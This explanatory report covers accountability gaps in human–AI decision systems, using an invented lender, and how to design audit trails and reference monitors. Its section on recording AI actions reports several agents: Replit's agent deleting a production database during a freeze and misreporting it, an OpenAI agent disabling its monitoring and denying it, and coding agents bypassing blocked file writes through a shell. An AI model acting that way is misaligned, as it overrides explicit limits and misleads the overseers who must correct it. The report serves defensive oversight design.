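# Unrecorded AI actions and human overrides: how accountability fails in human–AI decisions, and how to design records and audits that restore it

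## What accountability requires, and the three places where the record breaks

In a hybrid decision-making system, an AI system, people and an institution's rules jointly produce a decision. Lenders, benefits offices, police forces, hospitals and software companies all use such systems. The AI part may be a model that turns data into a score or recommendation, or an AI agent that uses software tools to take actions such as reading files or sending payments. People accept the output, change it or set it aside, while the institution chooses the AI system, sets the thresholds and decides what its staff may do. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules.

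Anyone reviewing such a decision has to look at more than the model. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) treat the decision as a process that begins when an organisation commissions a system and runs through design, training and testing to the individual case, its effects and any later investigation. They point out that problems often start outside the model, in the purpose an organisation uses it for or in the assumptions of the people around it.

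### The refused applicant

From here on, the example is an invented lender that handles 10,000 loan applications a month. An AI agent gathers each applicant's documents, a model recommends approval or refusal, a loan officer decides, and a credit committee sets the policy that officers follow.

In one case, the agent fetched an outdated income document without recording that it had done so. The model recommended approval, but the officer refused the loan and entered no reason. The officer was following a credit committee instruction to be stricter on borderline cases, and that instruction cited no test result.

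Nobody involved knows all of this. The officer knows about the instruction but not the stale document. The committee has never heard of the applicant, and the applicant has only a refusal letter.

### Accountability as answerability

Accountability means that somebody can require an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, judge them on it, and expose them to consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government, is the standard source for this idea. It describes a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct and may face consequences, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. A forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor or a journalist. At the loan desk, the officer answers to a manager, and the lender answers to regulators and courts.

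Bovens treats consequences as part of accountability because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" to the narrower "sanctions" because an ombudsman, for instance, often has no power to punish but still secures redress. Some scholars would consider reporting and debate enough.

Every stage of this definition depends on records, although it does not mention them. A forum needs records to identify the actor it questions and to establish the conduct it judges. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) therefore lists supporting records alongside actors, forums and consequences.

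The actor here is a person or an organisation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same test to AI itself and finds that in too many cases nobody can question today's systems, discuss their conduct with them or sanction them. The lender's agent cannot answer for the stale document, so somebody at the lender has to. Placing a human at the end of the process does not settle who that is. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put more weight on overall accountability than on a human in the loop. The refused applicant's case had a human in the loop, but that person gave no reason.

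People often treat transparency, explainability and liability as if they were accountability. Transparency means that information is available. The lender could publish its model's documentation and approval rates without anybody having to answer for this refusal. Bovens excludes transparency from the definition of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Explainability concerns how a model reached its output. A perfect explanation of the model would tell the applicant why it recommended approval, but not why the officer refused. Liability is legal responsibility for harm, and a court can order a lender to pay without anyone learning the officer's reasons. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, calls this "punishment without proof".

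*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) draws the lines differently, treating liability as a sub-concept of accountability. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since both works trace accountability to an actor who must justify conduct before a forum. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a lender insured against claims may think it has dealt with accountability when it has only dealt with the cost. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that outsiders need to understand the reasons for a government agency's decision and identify who is responsible for it, but he regards both as only preconditions for accountability. Good records are also a precondition, since a forum still has to use them to hold somebody to account.

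Records still matter when a forum holds a whole organisation responsible for its decisions. Bovens calls this approach corporate accountability, and notes that it spares courts and regulators from working out which official did what. It addresses what he calls the problem of many hands, where so many people have touched a decision that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. But it works best for the last stage, the consequences. A regulator that fines the lender still has not heard an explanation of the refusal, and the lender still does not know what to repair.

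### Three breaks in the record

An accountability gap is a point where nobody can hold anyone to account, because the organisation never recorded the necessary facts or cannot connect them. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes accountability as the work of establishing facts, assigning responsibility, and applying standards to conduct and to the reasons given for it. In a human–AI system, each task depends on a different record, and each record can fail separately.

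**An AI action with no record** leaves a reviewer unable to establish what happened. The income figure in the applicant's file looks like any other, so without an entry showing which document the agent opened and how old it was, the reviewer has no reason to suspect it. The loss is worse than it would be with a human clerk, whom a manager could at least ask. The lender also cannot tell how many of the month's other 9,999 files contain a figure from an outdated document.

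**A human override or acceptance with no record** leaves no way to establish who judged and what they judged. An override is a human act that changes, reverses or sets aside an AI system's output. The lender can detect the override here by comparing the model's recommendation with the final decision, but the comparison does not show why the officer made it. Acceptance is harder to see. Had the officer agreed with the model, the output and decision would match whether the officer had studied the file or clicked through it. Even a logged review does not settle this. Solozobov (2026) concedes in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* that his framework cannot tell a substantive override from a ceremonial one from trace data alone.

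Massachusetts has alleged something similar at Earnest Operations, a student-loan company that settled with the state for $2.5 million in July 2025, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Earnest denies the allegations. The settlement text, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, alleges that written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. It alleges that in practice, until 2018, underwriters could override the model on both approval and price, and Earnest had no practice for recording those decisions when underwriters made them. It also alleges that staff who refused an application had to pick reasons from a drop-down menu, and that they picked a different reason when the real one was missing.

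That last allegation describes a completed record that is wrong, which may be worse than an empty one because nobody looks for what is missing. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tested automated checks on synthetic decision records and found that a false record passes all of them. Checks on form can show that a reason is present, but confirming that it was the officer's reason requires evidence from outside the record.

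**An institutional decision with no link to technical evidence** leaves no way to tell on what basis the institution allowed the outcome. The committee's instruction may be recorded in signed minutes, but these show only that the committee met and agreed. Solozobov separates evidence that an organisation followed a process from evidence that lets someone reconstruct whether the process was adequate to the risk, and such minutes are only the first kind. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) includes the same failure among several it lists, where a record identifies who signed but doesn't explain the grounds they accepted. A committee makes the problem worse because its members share the decision and each can assume that someone else saw the figures. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which is about companies that build frontier AI, proposes recording who supplied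 the evidence, who challenged the decision and who made it, before anyone acts on it. The credit committee could have done this in one page. Earnest had a roughly similar control on paper. Its policy required staff to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met the fair-lending policy, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the officer never received any certifications.

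### Logs and audit trails

An audit trail requires more than a log, so a lender's likely reply that it logs everything is not enough. A log is a machine-written list of events with their times. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that links AI actions, human actions and institutional approvals so that a decision can be reconstructed. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also distinguishes the two. It defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, while its fullest definition of *audit trail* adds that the record must be sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events from inception to result.

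A set of logs is easy to mistake for an audit trail because both consist of timestamped entries. Suppose the lender keeps a complete model log, loan ledger and file of committee minutes. If the log identifies cases by session number, the ledger by application number and the minutes by neither, the lender has no audit trail, because nobody can show that a given recommendation preceded a given refusal, or that a given instruction was in force and in the officer's mind when the officer refused the loan.

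*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) argues that a trail assembled from logs after the fact is inadequate, because an explanation must record the reasoning as it occurred. This is right about reasons but seems too strict for plain events, since an investigator can often join two logs months later without losing anything if they share identifiers. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep the inputs to a decision and its outcome, but less often the step in between, where somebody applied a rule to the material. Somebody who writes that step down weeks later may get it right, but readers cannot tell whether it is the officer's real reason or an excuse found later.

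### Why two good records cannot replace the missing one

An organisation with two of the three records can still be far from accountable, as repairing the loan desk's records two at a time shows.

Suppose the officer had written "income too low for a borderline case" and the committee's instruction had cited a sound study of defaults, but the agent's action was still unrecorded. A reviewer would find a reasoned judgement under a justified policy and close the complaint, although the income figure came from an outdated document. The two good records would make the error harder to find. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead in this way, by suggesting that the fault lies in the wrong place.

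If instead the agent's record exists but the officer's is missing, the reviewer can see the stale document, the recommendation to approve and a well-founded instruction. The officer may have applied the instruction, distrusted the income figure or disliked the applicant's address. The evidence fits all three explanations equally well, even though one of them might be unlawful.

If the committee's evidence is missing, the reviewer still knows what the officer did and that the officer was obeying. Whether obeying led to a good decision depends on whether the strictness was warranted, and the individual file has no evidence about that. Solozobov gives a similar case from fraud detection. A transaction scores 0.72, just under the 0.75 threshold for human review, and passes. If it later proves fraudulent, the investigator has to ask whether the model scored it wrongly or whether the threshold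 was wrong for that type of transaction. Even a perfect record of the score answers only the first question. A bad threshold also causes harm in every case near it, so an inquiry limited to one file misses most of the harm.

### What each party cannot find out

The applicant cannot learn why the lender refused, or that the file contained an old income document, and so does not know that sending a recent payslip might have settled the matter. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors. A bank can comply only if it knows which documents its agent supplied.

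The lender, for its part, cannot write an honest refusal letter. If it operates in the United States, Regulation B, the federal rule on equal credit opportunity, obliges it to give specific reasons. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation from the US consumer finance regulator, ties those reasons to the stage the applicant failed:

- If the application passed the scoring stage and a person then refused it, the reasons must be factors that person reviewed.
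- If the score fell into a grey band and a person then refused it, the reasons must come from both the score and the person's assessment.

The lender does not know what the officer reviewed or whether the officer considered the case borderline. It can ask the officer, but nobody can check the answer. It cannot give the committee's instruction as its reason, because the regulation's text, reproduced in *Reg B adverse action*, a thread on a bankers' forum, treats a reference to the creditor's "internal standards or policies" as insufficient. The lender also does not know whether to fix the agent, retrain the officer or withdraw the instruction.

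A regulator wants to know whether this refusal was lawful and whether others like it were. It cannot test the lender's overrides for discrimination without reasons to compare, and it cannot judge the instruction against evidence the committee never cited. It can, however, penalise the absence of controls and order better records, as Massachusetts did. European regulators will have to wait for some of their powers. The EU AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that score people's creditworthiness, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

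The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's settlement with Earnest shows what one regulator required after finding the gap. For each application, Earnest must record the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, and the outcome. It must also document every decision in which a person exercised judgement and keep that documentation for at least four years. Records kept under these terms would have shown the officer's silent refusal. But the terms don't require a record of where each input came from, so the invented lender could comply with all of them and still not know that its agent had fetched the wrong document.

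## Choosing which events to record

Following the terms of the Earnest settlement would not have revealed the stale document, so the lender does better to start from its own process. A designer lists every point where the AI, a person or the institution can change the outcome, and ranks those points by how much harm an error would do and how easily the lender could reverse it. The designer then decides which fields to record for each point, and in how much detail.

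### Listing the points that can change an outcome

The simplest way to build the list is to follow one application from its arrival to the decision letter and note each act that could have changed the result if done differently. The model's recommendation and the officer's decision clearly belong on the list. The agent's choice of document is easier to leave out because it looks like clerical work, but the income figure in the file came from that document. ISO/IEC's draft standard on AI logging, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC 24970, 2025), includes acquiring and using stored or external data among the things a log can cover.

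The lender makes most institutional decisions before an application arrives, including the credit committee's instruction, the choice of model version and the approval threshold. These decisions do not appear in the applicant's file, so a designer who only follows the application will miss them. To find them, the designer has to ask who can change how the desk treats applications in general.

The list should also include things that failed to happen. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1), the draft European standard on logging, counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. At the loan desk, for example, a query to a credit bureau might time out, and the model would score the application without the answer.

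The first version of the list will be incomplete. The ISO/IEC draft says that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and that an event's relevance can change later. If the lender gives its agent a new tool, such as one for emailing applicants to request documents, the designer should review the list.

### Ranking them by harm and reversibility

Harm depends on how badly an error hurts someone and how many people it affects. Reversibility depends on whether the lender can undo the error and whether anyone would notice it in time. The first question in CEN's table of traceability levels is whether any harm is irreversible. If so, the system's provider has to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

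The designer should rank each point by the outcome it can lead to, not by how important the act looks. Fetching the wrong document, for example, can lead to a wrong refusal, even though fetching a document is a trivial act. Refusals also need fuller records than a lender might expect, given that no money leaves the bank. Missed payments reveal a bad approval, but a bad refusal may leave no sign unless the applicant complains. Solozobov similarly says that in fraud detection and welfare, a mistake that nobody appeals leaves no case file.

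The table applies this to the loan desk, with the most serious points at the top.

| Point | Harm if it goes wrong | Can the lender reverse it? | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit committee changes the policy | Affects every applicant the policy covers | Yes for new cases; for old ones, only by reopening them | Version, start date, approver, evidence cited |
| Staff change the model or its threshold | Can affect all 10,000 applications a month | Yes for new cases; for old ones, only by reopening them | Old and new versions, time, approver, test result |
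| Officer accepts or overrides the recommendation | A sound borrower gets no loan, or someone takes on a debt they cannot repay | Partly; a later approval may come too late | Officer, documents opened, recommendation, decision, reason, time |
| Agent fetches a document | A wrong figure enters the file, and perhaps many files | Yes, if someone notices before the decision | Document, its date and source, time, failed attempts |
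| Model makes a recommendation | Misleads the officer | Yes, until the officer decides | Model version, inputs, output, confidence |
| Agent sends an acknowledgement email | Minor confusion | Yes | Application number, time |

Another lender might reasonably put the officer first, because a family can lose a house over a refusal, while a committee can withdraw an instruction the next day. That would make little practical difference, since both points need a full record. The ranking matters more at the bottom of the table, where the lender decides which points to record in less detail. Recording less is sometimes justified because, as ISO/IEC notes, logging adds cost and complexity and can slow the AI system down.

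### Setting the fields with the Decision Event Schema

Designers can take the fields for each record from an existing template. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes the Decision Event Schema, which gives each decision one structured record. Solozobov argues that machine-learning tools log the model, policy software logs the rules, monitoring tools log the health of the system, and governance documents state what an organisation should record, but nothing requires these four layers to be linked for each decision. He surveyed more than 25 existing formats and found none that covered all four.

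The schema has six groups of fields:

- Decision context holds the decision's identifier, what triggered it, and each input with its source and version.
- Decision logic holds the rules, model output and policies behind the result, and how the system combined them.
- Decision boundary names the other systems that fed the decision or will use it, and what happens if one of them fails.
- Decision quality indicators give the model's confidence, the completeness and age of the data, and any thresholds the case crossed.
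- The human override record states whether a person changed the output, who it was, their reason, and how long they took.
- Temporal metadata gives the time, the record's place in the sequence, and a code that ties it to the previous record so that later changes show.

Solozobov meant each group to address a particular way that records decay. For example, overrides can become so routine that nobody reviews them any more.

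For the refused applicant, recording the input's source and version and the age of the oldest input would have shown that the income document was out of date, provided the agent could read the document's date. The schema covers the committee's instruction less well, because it has fields for a policy's identifier and version but none for the evidence behind the policy. Solozobov considered adding organisational context but rejected it as more than system logging can capture. The lender therefore needs a separate record of its institutional decisions.

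Every record must contain ten fields, including the output and a yes-or-no field for whether an override occurred. If one did, the record must also contain the original output, the new output, the time, the person and the reason. Software that checks records against the schema would have rejected the record of the officer's unexplained refusal, but it would have accepted any text as a reason.

Recording acceptances takes more care. If the lender stores each case as a model decision with a field for whether the officer changed it, the schema requires neither a name nor a reason when the officer agrees with the model, and the lender cannot tell who looked at the case. Because an officer decides every application at the loan desk, it is better to store the officer's decision as a human decision, linked to a separate record of the model's recommendation. The schema then requires a name and a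 reason every time.

### Choosing the level of detail

Solozobov offers three tiers of detail:

- A lightweight record of roughly 200 to 500 bytes contains little more than the compulsory fields.
- A sampled record of 2 to 5 kilobytes adds the context and a shortened account of the logic.
- A full record of 5 to 20 kilobytes covers all six groups.

The name "sampled" is misleading because the middle tier is for cases that cross a risk or confidence threshold, not a random selection. A lender that used the tier as intended would keep thin records of the cases where the model was confident but wrong. Adding a random selection of unflagged cases would help catch these errors.

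The tiers exist because some systems make decisions too fast to keep a full record of each one. Solozobov estimates that full records are possible up to about 100,000 decisions a second with the fastest methods, and up to a much lower rate with ordinary ones. He extrapolated these figures from published tests of other systems and did not measure them on his own schema.

The loan desk is far below all of these limits. If each of the 10,000 applications produced ten full records of 20 kilobytes, a month's records would take up about 2 gigabytes. The desk would write two or three records a minute on average, while the slowest method in Solozobov's estimates can write about three full records a second.

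Timing is another reason for the lender to keep full records from the start. Solozobov advises that high-risk systems use at least the middle tier for every decision, and the full tier when a person overrides the system or the case sets off an alert. But when the agent fetches a document, nobody knows whether an officer will override the model hours later. If the lender waits for the override before capturing the inputs, the agent may have already discarded them. For anything above the bottom row of the table, it is simpler to record in full, even though this takes more storage.

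Privacy is a better reason than storage to record less. By default, the schema stores personal data as a hash, a short code computed from the data. An auditor who has a payslip can use its hash to confirm that the agent used that payslip, but cannot recover the income from the hash, so the figure is lost if the lender has deleted the payslip. Solozobov suggests encryption for inputs that auditors will need to read. The lender can also keep the document's date and source in readable form, which would have been enough to catch the error here.

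### Choosing fields that let someone judge the decision

A record can have every field filled and still be useless to a reviewer. Solozobov distinguishes compliance evidence, which shows that staff followed a process, from governance evidence, which must let a reader reconstruct and evaluate the decision and must date from the time it was made. Designers can use this distinction to test each field.

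A tick-box marked "file reviewed" is compliance evidence because it shows that the officer completed a step. A record of the documents the officer opened, the recommendation on the screen and the officer's reason in their own words would let a reviewer judge whether the review was any good. According to Solozobov, many logging systems fall between the two. They keep enough to reproduce the model's answer from the same inputs, but not enough to tell whether the inputs or the model were right for the case.

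The schema has limits that no choice of fields would remove. It stores the inputs that the system received but does not check them against their source. It also cannot show whether an officer had enough time and information to judge properly, though a very short gap between recommendation and decision is a warning sign. Solozobov also accepts that his fields would become less informative with use, as staff learn to fill them in just to complete the form. A lender that adopts the schema will still need people to read the entries.

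### How the design of a system affects its records

Some systems produce these records more easily than others. Solozobov compared four designs by counting how many of the six groups each fills without extra logging. The last column shows his alternative scoring, which gives half credit for groups a system could fill with additional tools.

| Design | Groups filled | Score | Score with half credit |
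|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Hybrid of model and written rules | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Machine-learning model with human review | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| AI agents that delegate to one another | 0 of 6 | 0.00 | 0.17 |

A rule-based system scores well because its rules are the explanation. It loses a point only on timing, because the codes that link records need extra software. Staff can rerun a stored version of a machine-learning model, but its inputs, confidence and overrides are of limited use to a reviewer without additional recording.

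Agents score zero for different reasons. When one agent splits a task among several others, each keeps its own notes and may discard them when it finishes. The logs show which actions the agents took but not why anyone authorised them. Solozobov gives this score only to systems of several agents built on large general-purpose models, and says a single agent with a fixed set of tools may have only some of these problems. The lender's document-fetching agent is probably of this second kind, if the lender keeps its task narrow.

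Surprisingly, a hybrid scores higher in the table than a model with human review, even though it may involve fewer people. Written rules leave a record whenever they apply, including the threshold and the reason for sending a case to a person, while a human reviewer leaves only what somebody requires them to write down. The committee could therefore replace "Be stricter on borderline cases", which depends on each officer's idea of borderline, with a coded rule for a defined band of scores that creates an entry every time it applies. The entry would not show that the band was sensible, but a reviewer could find the cases it affected.

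Solozobov assigned all 24 ratings by reasoning about how each design works, without testing any organisation's records, and he leaves empirical validation to future work. The sizes of the gaps between scores also deserve little weight, because giving half credit for partial ratings raises the score of a model with human review from 0.17 to 0.58, although the designs stay in the same order. A later pilot, *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (Solozobov, 2026), ran his reconstruction software on worked examples from agent toolkits, not on a lender's live decisions.

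### The legal minimum in the European Union

European law requires less than the loan desk's table does. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the product after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation that uses it.

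Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A credit-scoring system is also high-risk, but Article 12 does not require its log to name the officer who checked the score.

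Three other articles fill in the duties around the log:

- Article 14 is about human oversight. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, the people overseeing a system should understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override its output.
- Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
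- Article 26 places the same minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must also put oversight measures in place and make sure that input data is relevant to the system's purpose, as VDE, the German electrical engineering association, explains.

None of the four articles expressly requires anyone to log an override, not even Article 14, which gives people the ability to override. Article 12 arguably covers overrides by implication, because the log has to support monitoring and a sudden run of overrides may be the first sign that a system is malfunctioning.

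That argument has some force for the fact that an override happened, but much less for the reason behind it. CEN's draft explains traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct, from the AI system's own logs, whether it was working as the approved version and within its intended purpose. An inspector could establish that without knowing why an officer refused a loan. The officer may also have entered the refusal in separate loan software, which the AI system's automatic log does not cover. A lender could plausibly satisfy Article 12 without recording any reasons. The Earnest settlement requires more on this point, as does California's SB 524, which makes police keep the first AI draft of a report.

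Article 12 contains no reference to tampering, although Solozobov describes it as requiring tamper-resistant logs. A lender may have good reasons to protect its log from tampering, but it should not cite Article 12 as imposing a specific duty to do so.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 set 2 December 2027 as the start date for credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III of the Act. For AI inside products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. The copy of *Article 12* at artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both dates.

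### Logging standards still in draft

Standards bodies are writing the detail that the Act leaves out. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the law. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. These drafts therefore matter more to a lender than most technical documents.

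ISO/IEC 24970 covers the general capabilities of a logging system and what it should record, and developers are meant to use it alongside a risk management process. It addresses overrides more directly than the Act does. The 2025 draft gives a "user override event" as an example of a log entry and has a section on logging triggered by human oversight, which VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises as covering interventions by users or operators. According to that summary, logs must mostly record errors and how the system handled them, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The summary does not mention a person's reason for departing from the output, so a lender following the draft should add that field.

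It is unclear whether ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, is finished. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, when Smith wrote that it was not yet final. StandICT, a European site that tracks standards, still lists it as a final draft. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", the format used for a published standard, but it lists the European version as a final draft. A lender should check with ISO before claiming to follow the published text.

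The European drafts are further behind. prEN 18229-1, on logging, went out for comment on 28 May 2026. CEN forecasts publication on 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties for credit scoring begin. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a lender that buys its model will depend largely on what the supplier builds. In the draft's contents list, the only heading for the people involved in reviewing results is in the part on remote biometric identification.

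Human oversight has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. It has the same intended audience and a similarly broad scope, with terminology, requirements and guidance for any sector, according to CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. BSI, the British standards body, issued it for comment on 30 July 2026 as *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The German consultation ran until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

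## Recording what the AI system did

A schema can list the fields a record needs, but software has to fill them in, and how far a reviewer can trust the record depends largely on which software does so. When the lender's agent fetches a payslip, the entry could come from any of four places.

| Source of the entry | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its notes or replies | The purpose it states for each step | Anything the model leaves out or gets wrong |
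| The software that runs the agent | The text the model received, its output, its tool requests and its version | What happens in programs that the agent starts outside this software |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Each request that passes through, with its details and the response | Requests that take another route, and the text that led to them |
| The resource, such as the document store | Every read or change, whatever route the request took | Requests that never arrived, and whom the agent was working for if several agents share an account |

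The lender needs more than one of these. The gateway can link a request to an application, and the document store can confirm which file it sent. If the agent reached the store by another route, the store would log a read with no matching gateway entry, which would at least give someone a reason to investigate.

In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen experiments on three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the access checks sat inside individual tools. When the file tool blocked a write, the agent could use a shell command to write the file instead. A log kept only by the file tool would also miss that write.

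### Why an agent's own account is not a record

The easiest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it or have it write a summary when it finishes. An accident at the coding company Replit shows the problem with both methods.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted a live database while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was using the agent to build an application. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent should have changed nothing.

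According to PC Gamer, the agent first reported that the database "appears empty" and that something had probably cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. It acknowledged the deletion only when Lemkin asked about it directly. It also reported that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. The restoration worked, according to the AI Incident Database's copy of a report by The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

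One of these statements concealed what the agent had done and the other exaggerated the damage, so nobody could have corrected the account by assuming that the agent always plays down its mistakes. Lemkin had also complained that the agent covered up bugs by creating fake data and fake reports. Anyone who checked the agent's summaries against that data might have found that they agreed, because the agent had written both.

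Even the confession is weak evidence. The model generated its explanation, that it had panicked when its queries came back empty, because Lemkin asked for one. Without a log of the commands, a reader cannot tell whether this was the real cause or only a plausible one. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed the deletion, which is better evidence that it happened.

Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claim about the database. That is workable for one person with one database, but a lender cannot challenge its agent's claims about 10,000 applications a month.

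The problem persists in newer models. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened its own monitoring and then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent's account can also fail by leaving something out, even if everything in it is true, as with the loan desk's unrecorded payslip.

A saved transcript of the agent's session can be as unreliable as a summary. Li and colleagues put a forged entry into the saved transcripts of all three coding agents. When each agent resumed its session, it loaded the forgery as a message from the user. The agents also accepted whatever time a tool gave them. An investigator who relied on such a transcript could blame someone for an instruction they never gave, dated to a time when they were not at work.

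### The reference monitor

Computer security has an old standard for software that supervises other software. A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. The idea goes back to a 1972 work by Anderson, and Li and colleagues apply its three conditions to agents:

- No access can bypass the monitor.
- The programs under its supervision cannot tamper with it.
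- People can verify that it works, which in practice means keeping it small.

Li and colleagues conclude that rules in an agent's prompt meet none of these conditions. Lemkin, for example, later complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. An agent can read an instruction and still run the command it forbids. Other text in the model's context can compete with the instruction, and nobody can prove in advance how the model will respond to both.

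A reference monitor works outside the model, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how it checks tool calls. When the agent requests a call, the monitor suspends it and works out the state that the call would produce. If the policy forbids that state, the monitor blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent. Otherwise the tool runs, and the monitor updates its representation of the system's state.

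This pause is also the best time to make a record, because the monitor has the full request and nothing has happened yet. Anderson's conditions apply to logging with little change. The logger has to capture every access, the agent must be unable to edit it, and it should be simple enough for an auditor to check.

*Agenra* (2026) shows how far a designer can take the last condition. In this system the agent may request actions, but it may not change the policy or issue approvals. By default, a small core examines each call. The core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and its functions come with proofs. The proofs do not cover the outside world, so if a directory returns the wrong address, the monitor can follow its rule correctly and still allow the wrong action. It also cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy. At the loan desk, even a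 proven monitor would have let the agent fetch the old payslip, because the agent had permission to read payslips, but it would have left an entry.

Designers should count the paths from agent to system before they state that a monitor covers every access. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway built inside an operating system for agents, first claimed that the gateway covered all of 123 paths. A later test listed every reachable synchronous path and found 59, of which the gateway covered 43, and the paper withdrew the claim. The gateway did cover the interfaces agents normally use to call tools, and the disclosed gaps included six paths at a lower level of the system. Few vendors are likely to publish a correction like this unprompted, so a lender buying a gateway should ask for the list of paths as well as the percentage covered.

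### File reads missing from Copilot's audit log

A log can be incomplete even when the agent does not write it. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarise a company's documents, and Microsoft's own software writes the audit log of what it reads. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file in an answer while the log had no record of that file. He was trying to generate log entries to test a product, as he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. He then found that a user could also cause the gap deliberately.

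*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) states more precisely that the log contained an event for the interaction, but the event did not identify the file. This flaw is harder to spot than a missing entry, because an auditor who compared the number of conversations with the number of events would have found nothing wrong.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft, which told him on 2 August that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", one step below the level at which it would have assigned a CVE, the public identifier for a known security flaw. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury, a founder of the security company Zenity, had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*. Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot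 after the fix and found the files listed correctly. That test supports the technical account, but the account of Microsoft's conduct comes mostly from Korman.

Microsoft said it did not assign a CVE because the fix would reach customers automatically, so they did not need to do anything. Customers did not need to act to get the software fixed, but the fix did not repair records from before August. If a lender had already relied on this log to tell an applicant that nobody had used Copilot to read their file, it needed to know that the log could not support that statement.

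The design left customers little other evidence of which files Copilot had read. When someone reads a file through Copilot, the log shows a Copilot interaction instead of the usual file-access event from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Korman thinks this is correct, because the user did not open the file directly. It would be safer to log both, with the SharePoint event marked as a read by Copilot on the user's behalf. If the wording of a request then removed the file's name from the Copilot record, the SharePoint record would still include it. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents had also failed to log certain administrative actions.

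### What each entry should contain

Microsoft's documentation now lists the fields that a Copilot audit record should have, which are a reasonable starting point. They include the agent's identifier and version, the model's name and version, each resource that Copilot accessed, what it did there, and whether it succeeded. The Decision Event Schema includes some of the same information for whole decisions. An entry about an agent's action also needs a few things that neither template fully specifies.

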